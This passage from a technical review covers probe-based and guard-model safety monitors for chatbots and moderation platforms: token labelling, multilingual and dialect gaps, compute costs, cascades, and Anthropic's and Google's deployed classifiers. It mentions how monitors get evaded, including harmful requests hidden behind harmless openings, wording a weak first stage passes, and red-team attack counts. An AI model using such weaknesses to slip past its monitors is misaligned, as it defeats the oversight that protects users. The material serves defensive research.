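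| NExT-Guard | A guard model's | Whole replies | Looks for tokens that activate selected features |
| AERIC | The chatbot's | Start of harm, plus paired safe and unsafe replies | Uses the marked start |

For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen team cut harmful replies off at each token and had several models continue them. A token became a candidate for the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains that this test alone would mark some tokens too early, because a model can continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, so a large Qwen model also had to judge the reply up to that token unsafe.

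Kelp needs no such procedure because its training treats the first ten tokens of every reply as harmless and gives the last ten the reply's label. Between them, it penalises decreases and abrupt changes in the risk score. With this training, Kelp's F1 in the any-token test rose from 50.9 to 83.3. However, the assumption that the first ten tokens are harmless is wrong for a reply that opens with an insult.

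Fang and colleagues call NExT-Guard "training-free" because it trains no classifier on token labels. Like Tillman and Mossing's SAE probe, it starts from each feature's maximum over the text. It then ranks the features by

s_j = (mean in unsafe replies − mean in safe replies) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

The method typically keeps the top 32 features. A token's risk is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by that feature's s_j. The method still needs a trained autoencoder and labelled replies for choosing the features.

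AERIC's main probe learns to predict whether harm will begin within the next 16 tokens. This requires training data that marks where harm begins, which comes from a dataset called FineHarm.

### ADTGuard

ADTGuard attaches about 15.6 million trainable parameters to a frozen model. At each token, one small network selects four layers based on the text so far. A second network combines the hidden states from those layers in order of depth, and a third carries an estimate of risk from token to token.

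Its training begins by copying the reply's label to every token, then replaces those labels over five rounds. For a harmful reply, the target at token t is

q_t = β + (1 − β) c_t

where c_t is the share of the previous round's total rise in risk that had happened by token t. If the score was flat for two tokens, then rose by 0.4 and by 0.2, the values of c are 0, 0, 0.67 and 1. With β at 0.5, the targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0.83 and 1. Wei and colleagues lower β from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0, so the final rounds rely entirely on the detector's own earlier scores. Targets for safe replies stay at 0. Nothing in the procedure checks the inferred start against a human judgment.

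The refined targets nevertheless made a large difference on 1,000 replies to risky prompts from a collection called S-Eval. With copied labels, ADTGuard wrongly stopped 137 of 467 safe replies and missed 10 of 533 unsafe ones. With the refined targets, it wrongly stopped 38 and missed 31. Its streaming F1, which counts a reply as flagged if any token triggers an alarm, rose from 87.7 to 93.6. When Wei and colleagues added the components one at a time, the refined targets raised streaming F1 by 6.1 points, the depth and time networks by 1.4, and choosing layers by less than 0.1. How the tokens are labeled therefore seems to matter more here than how the probe combines layers.

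Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the guard models on the same training data as ADTGuard, which makes the comparison fairer than most of those on public benchmarks. On completed replies, at least one guard beat ADTGuard on four of five datasets. In the any-token test, ADTGuard led on four of the five but trailed Qwen3Guard-Stream on the original WildGuard replies, 73.9 to 78.3. They fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Stream using only the end of each reply, which may have made its scores earlier in a reply less reliable.

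ADTGuard's lead over other probes is harder to judge. On new replies to WildGuard prompts, ADTGuard scored 85.9 and Kelp scored 60.1, while SIREN fell from 78.9 on completed replies to 55.9 in the any-token test. But Li and colleagues report 83.3 for Kelp on the same benchmark. They attached Kelp to the chat version of Qwen3-8B, whereas Wei and colleagues used the base version, so much of ADTGuard's apparent 26-point lead over Kelp may come from the difference in setup.

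Two published cases show how the scores behave within a reply. In the first, a user asks about online violence, and the chatbot discusses anonymity and accountability, using phrases such as "violent rhetoric". The risk score never exceeds 0.0036, and all 424 tokens reach the user. In the second, a user asks for euphemisms to ridicule someone's weight. The risk score passes 0.5 at token 105 of 236, so ADTGuard releases only the first 104 tokens. The user still receives four taunts, but not the remaining six or the closing reassurance that the ridicule isn't offensive.

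Wei and colleagues chose these cases from six candidates to illustrate success, so the cases don't show how often ADTGuard works this well. Token 105 is also a formatting mark, not the point where the harm begins. The second user had explicitly asked for ridicule, so checking the request might have prevented all ten taunts.

### How early the alarms come

Streaming F1 counts an alarm on the last token the same as one on the first harmful token, so timing needs a separate test. The Qwen team had people mark the sentence in which each of 813 replies first became unsafe or controversial. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. Its average F1 was only about two points below that of the version that reads the whole reply.

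Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 replies and found less accurate timing. Qwen3Guard-Stream's alarms tended to come before the harm, while NExT-Guard's had roughly the same distribution as the human marks. Both findings can be true, since an alarm can fall in the right sentence but before the harmful words. Matching distributions are weak evidence of good timing, because early alarms in some replies can balance late ones in others.

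NExT-Guard's average F1 on replies was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the next-best live system, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. That lead depends on one dataset, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard was ahead by 25 points. Without that dataset, its average would have been 1.6 points below Qwen3Guard-Stream's.

AERIC is meant to raise an alarm before harm appears in a reply, even when the harm is implicit, as in politely worded but dangerous advice. Its developers gave Qwen3-8B 320 harmful requests and instructed it not to refuse. AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of them, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But the comparison doesn't control for false alarms, because AERIC's threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe replies in its calibration data, while Qwen3Guard-Stream used its default setting.

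AERIC raised an alarm within eight tokens on 57.5% of the requests. Alarms that early probably reflect the request more than any prediction about the reply. On the two benchmarks of implicit harm, AERIC's AUROC was 0.714 and 0.858, about 0.03 to 0.04 above Qwen3Guard-Stream's. These figures use the average at the end of each reply, so they don't measure early prediction either.

### Stopping a reply by mistake

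According to *FreoStream* (2026), live monitors block sensitive but harmless replies partly because they score them before the later text is written. In fiction, a false alarm might cut off a scene in the middle of a villain's threat. The reader loses the ending, and the writer may not know which words triggered the block.

The consequences can be worse in counselling. Suppose a user describes a violent partner, and the chatbot begins, "When he says he will kill you, take it seriously. Here is how to get help tonight." If an alarm stopped the reply at "kill you", the user would see the threat but not the advice. Smoothing the scores helps only if the average stays below the threshold until the advice begins.

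AERIC addresses this problem with a second probe that lowers the risk score when a reply is intense but supportive. Adding this probe raised AUROC on a benchmark of harmful advice from 0.687 to 0.843. Its developers still warn that hard stops can cut replies off in confusing ways and fail users who need careful support.

Wrong stops could also outnumber correct ones. If ADTGuard's error rates on S-Eval held in traffic where 0.5% of replies were harmful, only about one stop in 18 would be correct. The actual share could be higher, because ordinary replies should be easier to recognise as safe than replies to risky prompts. The risk of wrong stops is still a reason not to end the conversation at every alarm.

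One alternative is to hold back a short stretch of text and rewrite it after an alarm. The Qwen team tested this with a 40-token buffer and up to five retries, using Qwen3Guard-Stream to monitor Qwen3-4B. With the chatbot's reasoning mode off, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and an automated judge's quality score rose from 50.0 to 66.4. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. A buffer also makes slow smoothing less risky, because an alarm that comes six tokens late can still catch the abuse before anyone reads it. A false alarm delays the reply and changes a passage, but the user still gets the rest of the reply.

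The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a similarly selective approach for medical conversations, in which a probe on the chatbot's hidden states triggers changes only where they are needed. It also introduces a benchmark that tests whether a detector avoids flagging a harmless opening and identifies where the harm starts.

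## Languages, dialects and local rules

Most results so far concern English text and general-purpose definitions of harm. Many platforms serve people who write in other languages, mix several in one sentence, or live under different laws. For these users, a moderation system can miss abuse in unfamiliar words or flag ordinary speech that looks abusive to outsiders.

### Two classifiers built for Singapore

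Singlish is an English creole that borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and it has its own slurs. For example, some forum users call Indian nationals "ceca", after the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India. A classifier trained on American or British text is unlikely to detect the slur.

*LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes a linear classifier that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, trained on text embeddings. Mishra and colleagues used the same kind of classifier as one of their baselines. It is closely related to a linear probe but doesn't need access to a chatbot's hidden states. However, a team has to run the embedding model on every text.

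Foo and Khoo collected 138,000 forum comments and had three language models label them. For training, they kept only the labels on which all three models agreed. The table compares LionGuard's AUPRC with that of three general systems.

| Category | LionGuard | OpenAI | Perspective API | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.480 | 0.228 | 0.212 | 0.190 |
| Harassment | 0.413 | 0.081 | 0.126 | – |
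| Violence | 0.514 | 0.137 | 0.073 | 0.005 |

The gaps are large, but the whole dataset contained only 101 harassing and 153 violent comments. The test set was 15% of the data, so it probably had about 15 harassing and 23 violent comments. The same three language models labelled both the training and test data, which favoured LionGuard. People also found the task hard. When three crowd workers labelled each of about 12,000 comments, all three agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" for only 52.9% of them.

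In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained LionGuard's successor on 26,207 texts. LionGuard 2 feeds an OpenAI embedding of 3,072 numbers into a small neural network with separate outputs for each category. The next table gives F1 scores in percent on RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark, and BeaverTails, a general English one. The hate columns use the milder of LionGuard 2's two levels, which covers discriminatory remarks.

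| System | Hate, RabakBench | Insults, RabakBench | Violence, RabakBench | Hate, BeaverTails | Insults, BeaverTails | Violence, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 72.6 | 56.1 | 40.0 | 39.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| Amazon | 71.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 58.1 | 49.8 | 43.6 |
| OpenAI | 43.0 | 50.5 | 57.7 | 30.7 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Google | 56.1 | 40.7 | – | 40.9 | 43.0 | – |
| Microsoft | 24.5 | 44.1 | – | 16.8 | 43.5 | – |
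| Llama Guard 4 | 50.1 | 3.0 | 25.6 | 51.6 | 0.6 | 37.9 |

On Singaporean text, LionGuard 2 led on hate and insults but trailed Amazon and OpenAI on violence. On BeaverTails, Amazon's service beat it in all three categories. Some of the low scores reflect mismatched definitions. For example, Llama Guard has no category for insults, so Tan and colleagues used its "defamation" category. The team also built RabakBench around LionGuard 2's categories, which gives their system an advantage on that benchmark.

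LionGuard 2 reached an F1 of 88.1 on the overall decision between safe and unsafe for Singlish, compared with 69.6 for Amazon, the next best. On Tamil it scored 66.6, below Google's 73.4. A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on Tamil, and adding training texts machine-translated into Malay and Tamil lowered that to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translation model softened or misunderstood the abuse.

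In a pilot with about 31,000 Singlish sentences, they also fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B. It scored 89.8 on RabakBench's Singlish texts, compared with 85.8 for the embedding classifier. On an internal test set, the two scored almost the same. Fine-tuning took 16 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, while the embedding classifier trained in 60 seconds on an ordinary processor (probably not counting the time to compute the embeddings).

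As released, Llama Guard 3 scored only 55.2 on the same Singlish texts. Local training data therefore added about 35 points, while the choice between fine-tuning and a small classifier changed the score by four. Another experiment supports this. With the architecture held constant, training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for training on public English datasets alone. Neither LionGuard study tested a probe on a chatbot's hidden states, so it is unknown whether one would do better than the embeddings.

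### Using an English probe in other languages

A team without local labels might train a probe in English and use it in other languages. This could work if the model represents a threat and its Swahili translation in similar ways. If the probe fails, changing the threshold can fix some failures but not others. Suppose harmful requests score around 8 in English and harmless ones around 2, so a threshold of 5 separates them. If the Swahili scores are around 4 and 1, the same threshold misses most harmful requests, but lowering it to 2.5 solves the problem. If harmful and harmless requests both score around 3 in Swahili, no threshold can separate them.

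Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that safety failures in poorly resourced languages were mostly repairable. They tested three chat models in 23 languages, which they grouped by how much web text exists in each. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten best-resourced languages but only 43.9% in the six worst-resourced. A direction computed from the ten best-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the others, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. However, harmful requests scored lower on this direction in the poorly resourced languages. Resetting the threshold with one or two labelled examples of each class often improved F1.

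Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless requests in that study were too easy to recognise. They trained one probe on AdvBench and Alpaca and another on XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones, using only the English versions. Then they tested both on machine translations into nine languages. These are some of the AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

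| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, showed a similar pattern. Bad translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the loss was 0.208 in Telugu but only 0.019 in Vietnamese, which had about the same translation quality by an automatic measure. Another possible explanation is how models split words into tokens. Qwen needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, but it also needs more than five in Hindi, where the loss was small. Nine languages are too few to determine whether token splitting is a cause.

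The two probes used different layers as well as different harmless prompts. The XSTest probe used layer 23 of 28, and the other used layer 13. *Qwen-Scope* reports that toxicity features overlap most between languages in the middle layers, so some of the loss may come from using a later layer. The foreign prompts were translations of the probe's training prompts, so the French score doesn't show how the probe would handle new requests, and the Amharic score is worse than it looks.

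Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers correct translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they computed r, the average hidden state of harmful prompts minus that of safe ones, and measured how much of the English difference remained:

retained share = 100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

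The retained share was below 10%, and sometimes negative, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language in the main results. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the prompts to suit local culture changed little on average. A low retained share is a warning sign, but it measures only the average gap between the classes. A small gap can still separate them if the scores within each class vary even less.

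An alternative is to train on several languages. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B. They chose the layer where translations of the same sentence were most similar relative to unrelated sentences. Their training data were 2,800 English examples translated into about half of a set of 73 languages, which included 20 ciphers such as base64. In the languages left out of training, OmniGuard averaged 81.9% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model fine-tuned on the same languages.

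That lead comes entirely from five of the seven test sets. A classifier that flagged almost nothing scored under 3% on those five, so they must contain almost only harmful prompts, and accuracy on them barely reflects false alarms. On the other two, which include harmless text, the fine-tuned PolyGuard was ahead by about one point. The released PolyGuard also did better on Ukrainian posts, 76.1% to 73.1%. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer the hidden-state classifier on accuracy for moderating posts.

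*Qwen-Scope* also tested labelled toxic text instead of requests to a chatbot. Sparse autoencoder features chosen in English reached an F1 above 0.90 on English text and transferred well to Russian and French, but were much weaker on Arabic and Chinese, and especially on Amharic. Models that write a verdict can also get worse in other languages after training on English. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), full training on English hate-speech data had this effect on a model, while light training generally did not.

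These results make an English probe a reasonable starting point for French or Spanish. For Amharic or Telugu, a team would need native speakers to write and label both abusive texts and harmless ones that resemble them, because a near-total failure could go unnoticed on easy test data.

### Dialects and groups that are targets of abuse

The best-documented dialect problem concerns African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so some of the bias was already in the labels. A probe trained on the same labels would learn that bias too.

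Suppose 0.5% of messages are violations and a classifier catches 90% of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, about 31% of its flags are correct. If that rate is 2% for speakers of one dialect, only about 18% of the flags on their messages are correct.

Raising the threshold for everyone reduces these false alarms but lets through more abuse, including abuse aimed at the same speakers. It may not remove the disparity either. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a small study of one toxicity model, the false positive rate was higher for African American English than for standard English at almost every threshold. A platform can fairly easily set a separate threshold for each language, but setting one for a dialect would mean guessing who the writer is, which raises other problems.

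Classifiers also react to words associated with particular groups. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They too often flagged reclaimed slurs, replies to hate speech, and texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed indirect hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. In an earlier test cited by Sabadin and colleagues, four classifiers passed only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights."

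Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages, using hateful and harmless sentences with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system's ranking of the sentences was reliably less accurate than an individual native speaker's classification would be. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters. Sabadin and colleagues also warn against reporting only false alarms, because a system that gives low scores to everything in a language will flag few harmless texts and look fair while missing most of the abuse.

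None of these studies measured a hidden-state probe's false alarms by dialect or group, and there seems to be no published test that does. The bias could be smaller with such a probe, because hidden states reflect context. It could also persist, because slurs strongly shift the hidden states that Zhang and colleagues measured, and because a chatbot's training can favour standard English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score replies during that training, were 4% less accurate on average on African American Language and often gave higher scores to mainstream English.

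A platform could test whether its own probe wrongly flags one group's messages more often than another's. It would need about 1,140 permitted messages from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 2% and 4%, at the usual 5% significance level.

### When the rules change

The definition of hate changed between the two LionGuard systems. In 2024, LionGuard's definition included attacks based on sexual orientation. Under LionGuard 2's labelling instructions, sexuality is not a protected trait in Singapore, so the same attack counts as an insult. A platform that removed hate but allowed insults would remove the post under the first definition and leave it up under the second.

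A probe can't apply the new definition until someone retrains it. The texts haven't changed, so the team can reuse their stored vectors and refit the classifier in a minute or two. Most of the work is relabelling the texts. Foo and Khoo paid their crowd workers 0.20 Singapore dollars per text. At that rate, three human labels for each of LionGuard 2's 26,207 texts would cost about 15,700 Singapore dollars, though a team could relabel only the texts that the change might affect. Both LionGuard teams used language models for most of their labelling, so they could edit the prompt and run it again.

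New slang or a new form of abuse also requires new examples, but perhaps not many. Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard's accuracy on requests disguised as computer code rose from about 50% to nearly 100% with fewer than five examples. But the harmful texts were requests from AdvBench and the harmless ones were online comments, so the result may show only that a few examples are enough to tell requests from comments.

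If a model reads a written policy, its operator can replace the old definition with the new one and apply it immediately, without retraining. But the model may not follow the change. Latent Policy Guard mostly failed to do so in Sadhu and colleagues' test. The operator therefore still needs labelled cases of what the new rule allows and prohibits to check that it works, though far fewer than a probe needs for training.

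The better choice depends on how often the rules change and how many sets of rules there are. A company that moderates for hundreds of clients, each with its own policy, would need to collect labels for each client's probe, so a policy-reading model is more practical if it passes such checks. A platform with one policy that it revises twice a year can easily retrain a probe after each revision. The platform can also use both, moderating with the policy-reading model for the first days after a change while the platform labels data for the new probe.

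Replacing the underlying model is another reason to revisit a probe. Tsatsos found that probes trained on a base model ranked prompts about as well on two of its successors, even though the direction that best separated harmful prompts had rotated by up to 35 degrees. He still advises recalibrating the threshold on the platform's own data. Tan and colleagues warn that LionGuard 2 may need retraining and new tests when OpenAI updates the embedding model it depends on, even if Singapore's rules stay the same.

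## What probes cost and how deployed systems use them

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with eight billion parameters performs about 16 billion. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000, roughly two million times fewer. This is the main reason to put probes into live chatbots. But the advantage disappears if the model wasn't going to process the text anyway, and most live systems pair the probe with a classifier that needs more computation.

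### Counting operations

More elaborate probes cost more, but still far less than a language model. These estimates assume that every parameter takes part once per token.

| Classifier | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8,200 |
| Linear probe on all 32 layers | 262,000 |
| ADTGuard's added networks | 31 million |
| Meyoyan and Del Corro's self-attention probe | 70 million |
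| Separate text classifier with 300 million parameters | 600 million |
| Guard model with eight billion parameters | 16 billion |

An attention-pooled probe might seem to need all the earlier tokens again at every step. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that it doesn't. It's enough to keep two running totals:

A_t = A_{t−1} + exp(q · h_t) × (v · h_t)

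B_t = B_{t−1} + exp(q · h_t)

The score after token t is A_t / B_t, so the cost per token stays the same however long the conversation gets.

These counts leave out copying hidden states out of the model and keeping track of each conversation, which a serving system also has to do. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* gives the probe's total overhead as less than 0.5% of the cost of serving the chatbot.

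A platform that checks posts has no chatbot computation to reuse, so it must run a language model just to get the activations. Running an eight-billion-parameter model over a 200-token post takes 3.2 trillion operations, and the probe adds almost nothing. A graphics processor that sustains 125 trillion operations per second would need about 71 hours to process ten million posts, so a platform that receives that many each day would have to keep three running around the clock. Many platforms could afford this, but a guard model of the same size would need about as much computation, and a 300-million-parameter text classifier would need 27 times less.

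The platform can save computation by running the model only up to the layer it probes. A hidden state at layer 12 depends only on the first 12 layers, so a probe there needs less than 40% of a 32-layer model's computation. This is reasonable to try because Waldis and colleagues found toxicity most readable in the first third of the layers.

### SIREN's factor of four

*LLM Safety From Within* reports that guard models need about four times as much computation as SIREN. Its appendix counts a guard's operations as

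Σ [2L(S + k)D + 2N], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

where L is the number of layers, S the length of the input (128 tokens), D the size of a hidden state and N the number of parameters. Each of the four terms is the cost of generating one token of a verdict such as "Safety: Unsafe". The formula has no term for reading the 128 input tokens, which costs about 2NS and is most of the work.

The main text then counts SIREN as a single pass through the model. Four generated tokens against one pass gives a factor of four, but only if SIREN's pass costs the same as generating one token. In fact it covers the whole input. If both systems have to read the text, and the guard stores its intermediate results as the appendix assumes, the ratio is roughly

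(S + 4) / S

The guard's four extra tokens add 3% for a 128-token text and 2% for a 200-token one, although a long policy in its prompt could add more.

The factor of four is far too low in a chatbot. The appendix's formula for SIREN counts only the operations in its final network, on the assumption that the chatbot has already computed the hidden states. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters, so it needs at most about 28 million operations per text. A separate four-billion-parameter guard needs about a trillion operations to read 128 tokens, roughly 37,000 times as many.

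Running time depends on more than the number of operations. On a lightly loaded processor, loading the model's weights from memory can take longer than the calculations, so generating one token may take almost as long as reading a short text. A guard that generates four tokens in sequence could therefore be several times slower than SIREN, even on a platform. An operator can avoid most of this delay by comparing the guard's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where the label would appear, instead of generating the whole verdict.

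### How good a classifier the same money buys

Comparing a probe with a guard as large as the chatbot overstates how much compute the probe saves, because a guard can be much smaller than the chatbot. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes at recognising prompts that sought help with biological weapons. The researchers trained them all on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and measured their performance at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

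| Method | Extra computation, as a share of the chatbot's | Closest separate classifiers in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Chatbot's last layer, retrained as a classifier | 4.25% | About level with the one costing 25% |

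The compute estimates for the probes and the retrained layer are partly illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential. The researchers report that a linear probe performs about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the chatbot's size. Replacing that classifier with a probe would therefore save about 2% of the computation used to run the chatbot. That saving is worthwhile at a large company's scale, but smaller than a reader might expect from "two million times fewer operations".

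The added question works like suffix-only prompting, and here it used far more compute than the moving average without clearly improving detection. Retraining the last layer looks like a better use of a few per cent of extra compute, although it requires access to the model's weights and adds a delay on prompts that an ordinary probe doesn't.

### Forwarding suspicious messages

Instead of choosing between a probe and a guard, an operator can build a cascade, in which the probe reads everything and forwards only suspicious messages to the guard. Cunningham and colleagues give the cost as

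C = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on all traffic, and f is the share of harmless messages that the first stage forwards. In their tests, a moving-average probe or a retrained layer as the first stage cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

Suppose a service handles a million messages, of which 0.5% break its rules. The probe forwards 5% of all messages to the guard, including 85% of the violations. The guard catches 90% of the violations it receives. It would wrongly flag 0.5% of permitted messages if it checked all of them, but it wrongly flags 4% of the permitted messages the probe forwards, because these look more suspicious than most.

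| | Guard reads everything | Probe forwards 5% to the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the guard reads | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Violations caught, of 5,000 | 4,500 | 3,825 |
| Violations missed | 500 | 1,175 |
| Permitted messages flagged | 4,975 | 1,830 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 68% |

The cascade takes a twentieth of the work of running the guard on every message, and it raises fewer false alarms because a message needs a high score from both classifiers. But its recall is 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, and would be at most 85% even with a perfect guard. The probe misses 750 violations, of which the guard would have caught about 675, or fewer if the two classifiers tend to miss the same messages.

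The guard's statistics don't include these losses. To measure them, the operator can send a random sample of the passed messages to the guard or to human reviewers. In this example, about one passed message in 1,270 is a violation, so finding ten would take a sample of about 12,700. Cunningham and colleagues also worry that attackers need only find wording that the weak first stage scores as harmless with high confidence.

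The saving again depends on where the first stage gets its hidden states. With the cost of an eight-billion-parameter guard on all traffic set to 1:

| Setting | First stage | Guard on 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a probe on its own hidden states | Almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Platform with a probe on a separate eight-billion-parameter model | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Platform with a text classifier of 300 million parameters | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

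In the second row, the platform pays more than it would for the guard alone and catches fewer violations. The first stage of a cascade should be small.

A small first stage can take longer than the larger model behind it. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a cascade without probes, in which a word-based classifier on an ordinary processor settled 123 of 130 requests and forwarded seven to a 322-million-parameter model on a specialised chip. The average request took 41.6 milliseconds because the word-based stage alone needs almost 39. Running the larger model on every request would have taken about 21.8 milliseconds each, so the cascade saves time on the specialised chip but makes users wait longer.

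### Which messages to forward

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues forward the cases on which the probe is least certain. In *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, they trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. One of their six test collections consists of conversations about harm to others, but the probes don't target harassment specifically. Their best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the computation. But at a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. They conclude that probes work better as the first stage of a cascade than as the only monitor.

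Their cascade sends a language-model monitor the messages whose probe scores are closest to the median, then averages the two scores. With one fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter monitor, forwarding 40% of the messages worked as well as having the monitor score all of them. The cascade performed almost as well as the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, with a fraction of the compute.

Forwarding the 5% of messages around the median score would fail in ordinary moderation. Half of the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes, so the median score lay near the boundary between the classes. If only 0.5% of messages are violations, almost every message forwarded to the guard would be plainly harmless. An operator has to forward the messages with the highest scores instead, or those with scores near a threshold chosen on realistic traffic.

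Hand-written examples also exposed gaps in the probe. A request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona, followed by precise instructions for harassing people on the streets, scored lower because of its harmless opening. A question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery triggered a false alarm just because it contained the word "emergency". In a cascade, the guard can correct the false alarm, but the harassment request may score too low to be forwarded to it.

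### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on Claude's hidden states scores every exchange during generation. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too. The final score is

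0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe reads all layers and has to raise an alarm partway through a reply, although the training labels cover whole exchanges. Its training first averages the score over 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

It then minimises a weighted sum of the usual logistic loss ℓ at each position:

Σ_t w_t × ℓ(y, z̄_t), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

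Here y is the label of the whole exchange, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If the averaged scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the third position gets about 99% of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, training therefore does almost nothing to raise the probe's scores for the harmless opening. When the exchange is harmless, nearly all the penalty comes from the false alarm at the third position. In live use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it needs only one stored number per conversation.

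On about 7,000 attacks that people had written against earlier systems, the probe almost matched the separate Haiku classifier and did better than a separate classifier about a third of that size. The averaging, the weighting, and reading all layers instead of a few each helped. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block anything alone.

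The researchers tested the whole system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment that recorded decisions without enforcing them. They compare it with three earlier designs:

| System | Relative computation | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
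| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Compute falls about fortyfold, from 150 to 3.5, but roughly a factor of three comes from a newer second-stage classifier that uses less compute. The comparison with the third row, which shows an eightfold saving, better isolates the probe's effect. In that row's system, the small text classifier used about 77% of the compute, and the larger classifier, which read about 10% of traffic, used the other 6.4 units. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes nearly all of that 77%. The probe also forwarded only 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the larger classifier's compute to 6.4 × 0.55, or 3.5 units. Most of the eightfold saving therefore comes from the probe's near-zero compute, and the rest comes from forwarding less traffic.

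The refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system, but slightly above the rates of the two designs just before this one. Nobody labelled the refused exchanges, so the false positive rate is unknown, but the system would have refused at most about one harmless exchange in 2,000.

People hired to attack the system spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and there is about a 12% chance they would have found one or none. The result is consistent with better protection but doesn't establish it.

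### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They used only 3,175 training examples, all fairly short, and tested the probes on other kinds of input, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens with an attack request buried in code. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products.

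| Classifier | Ordinary short requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
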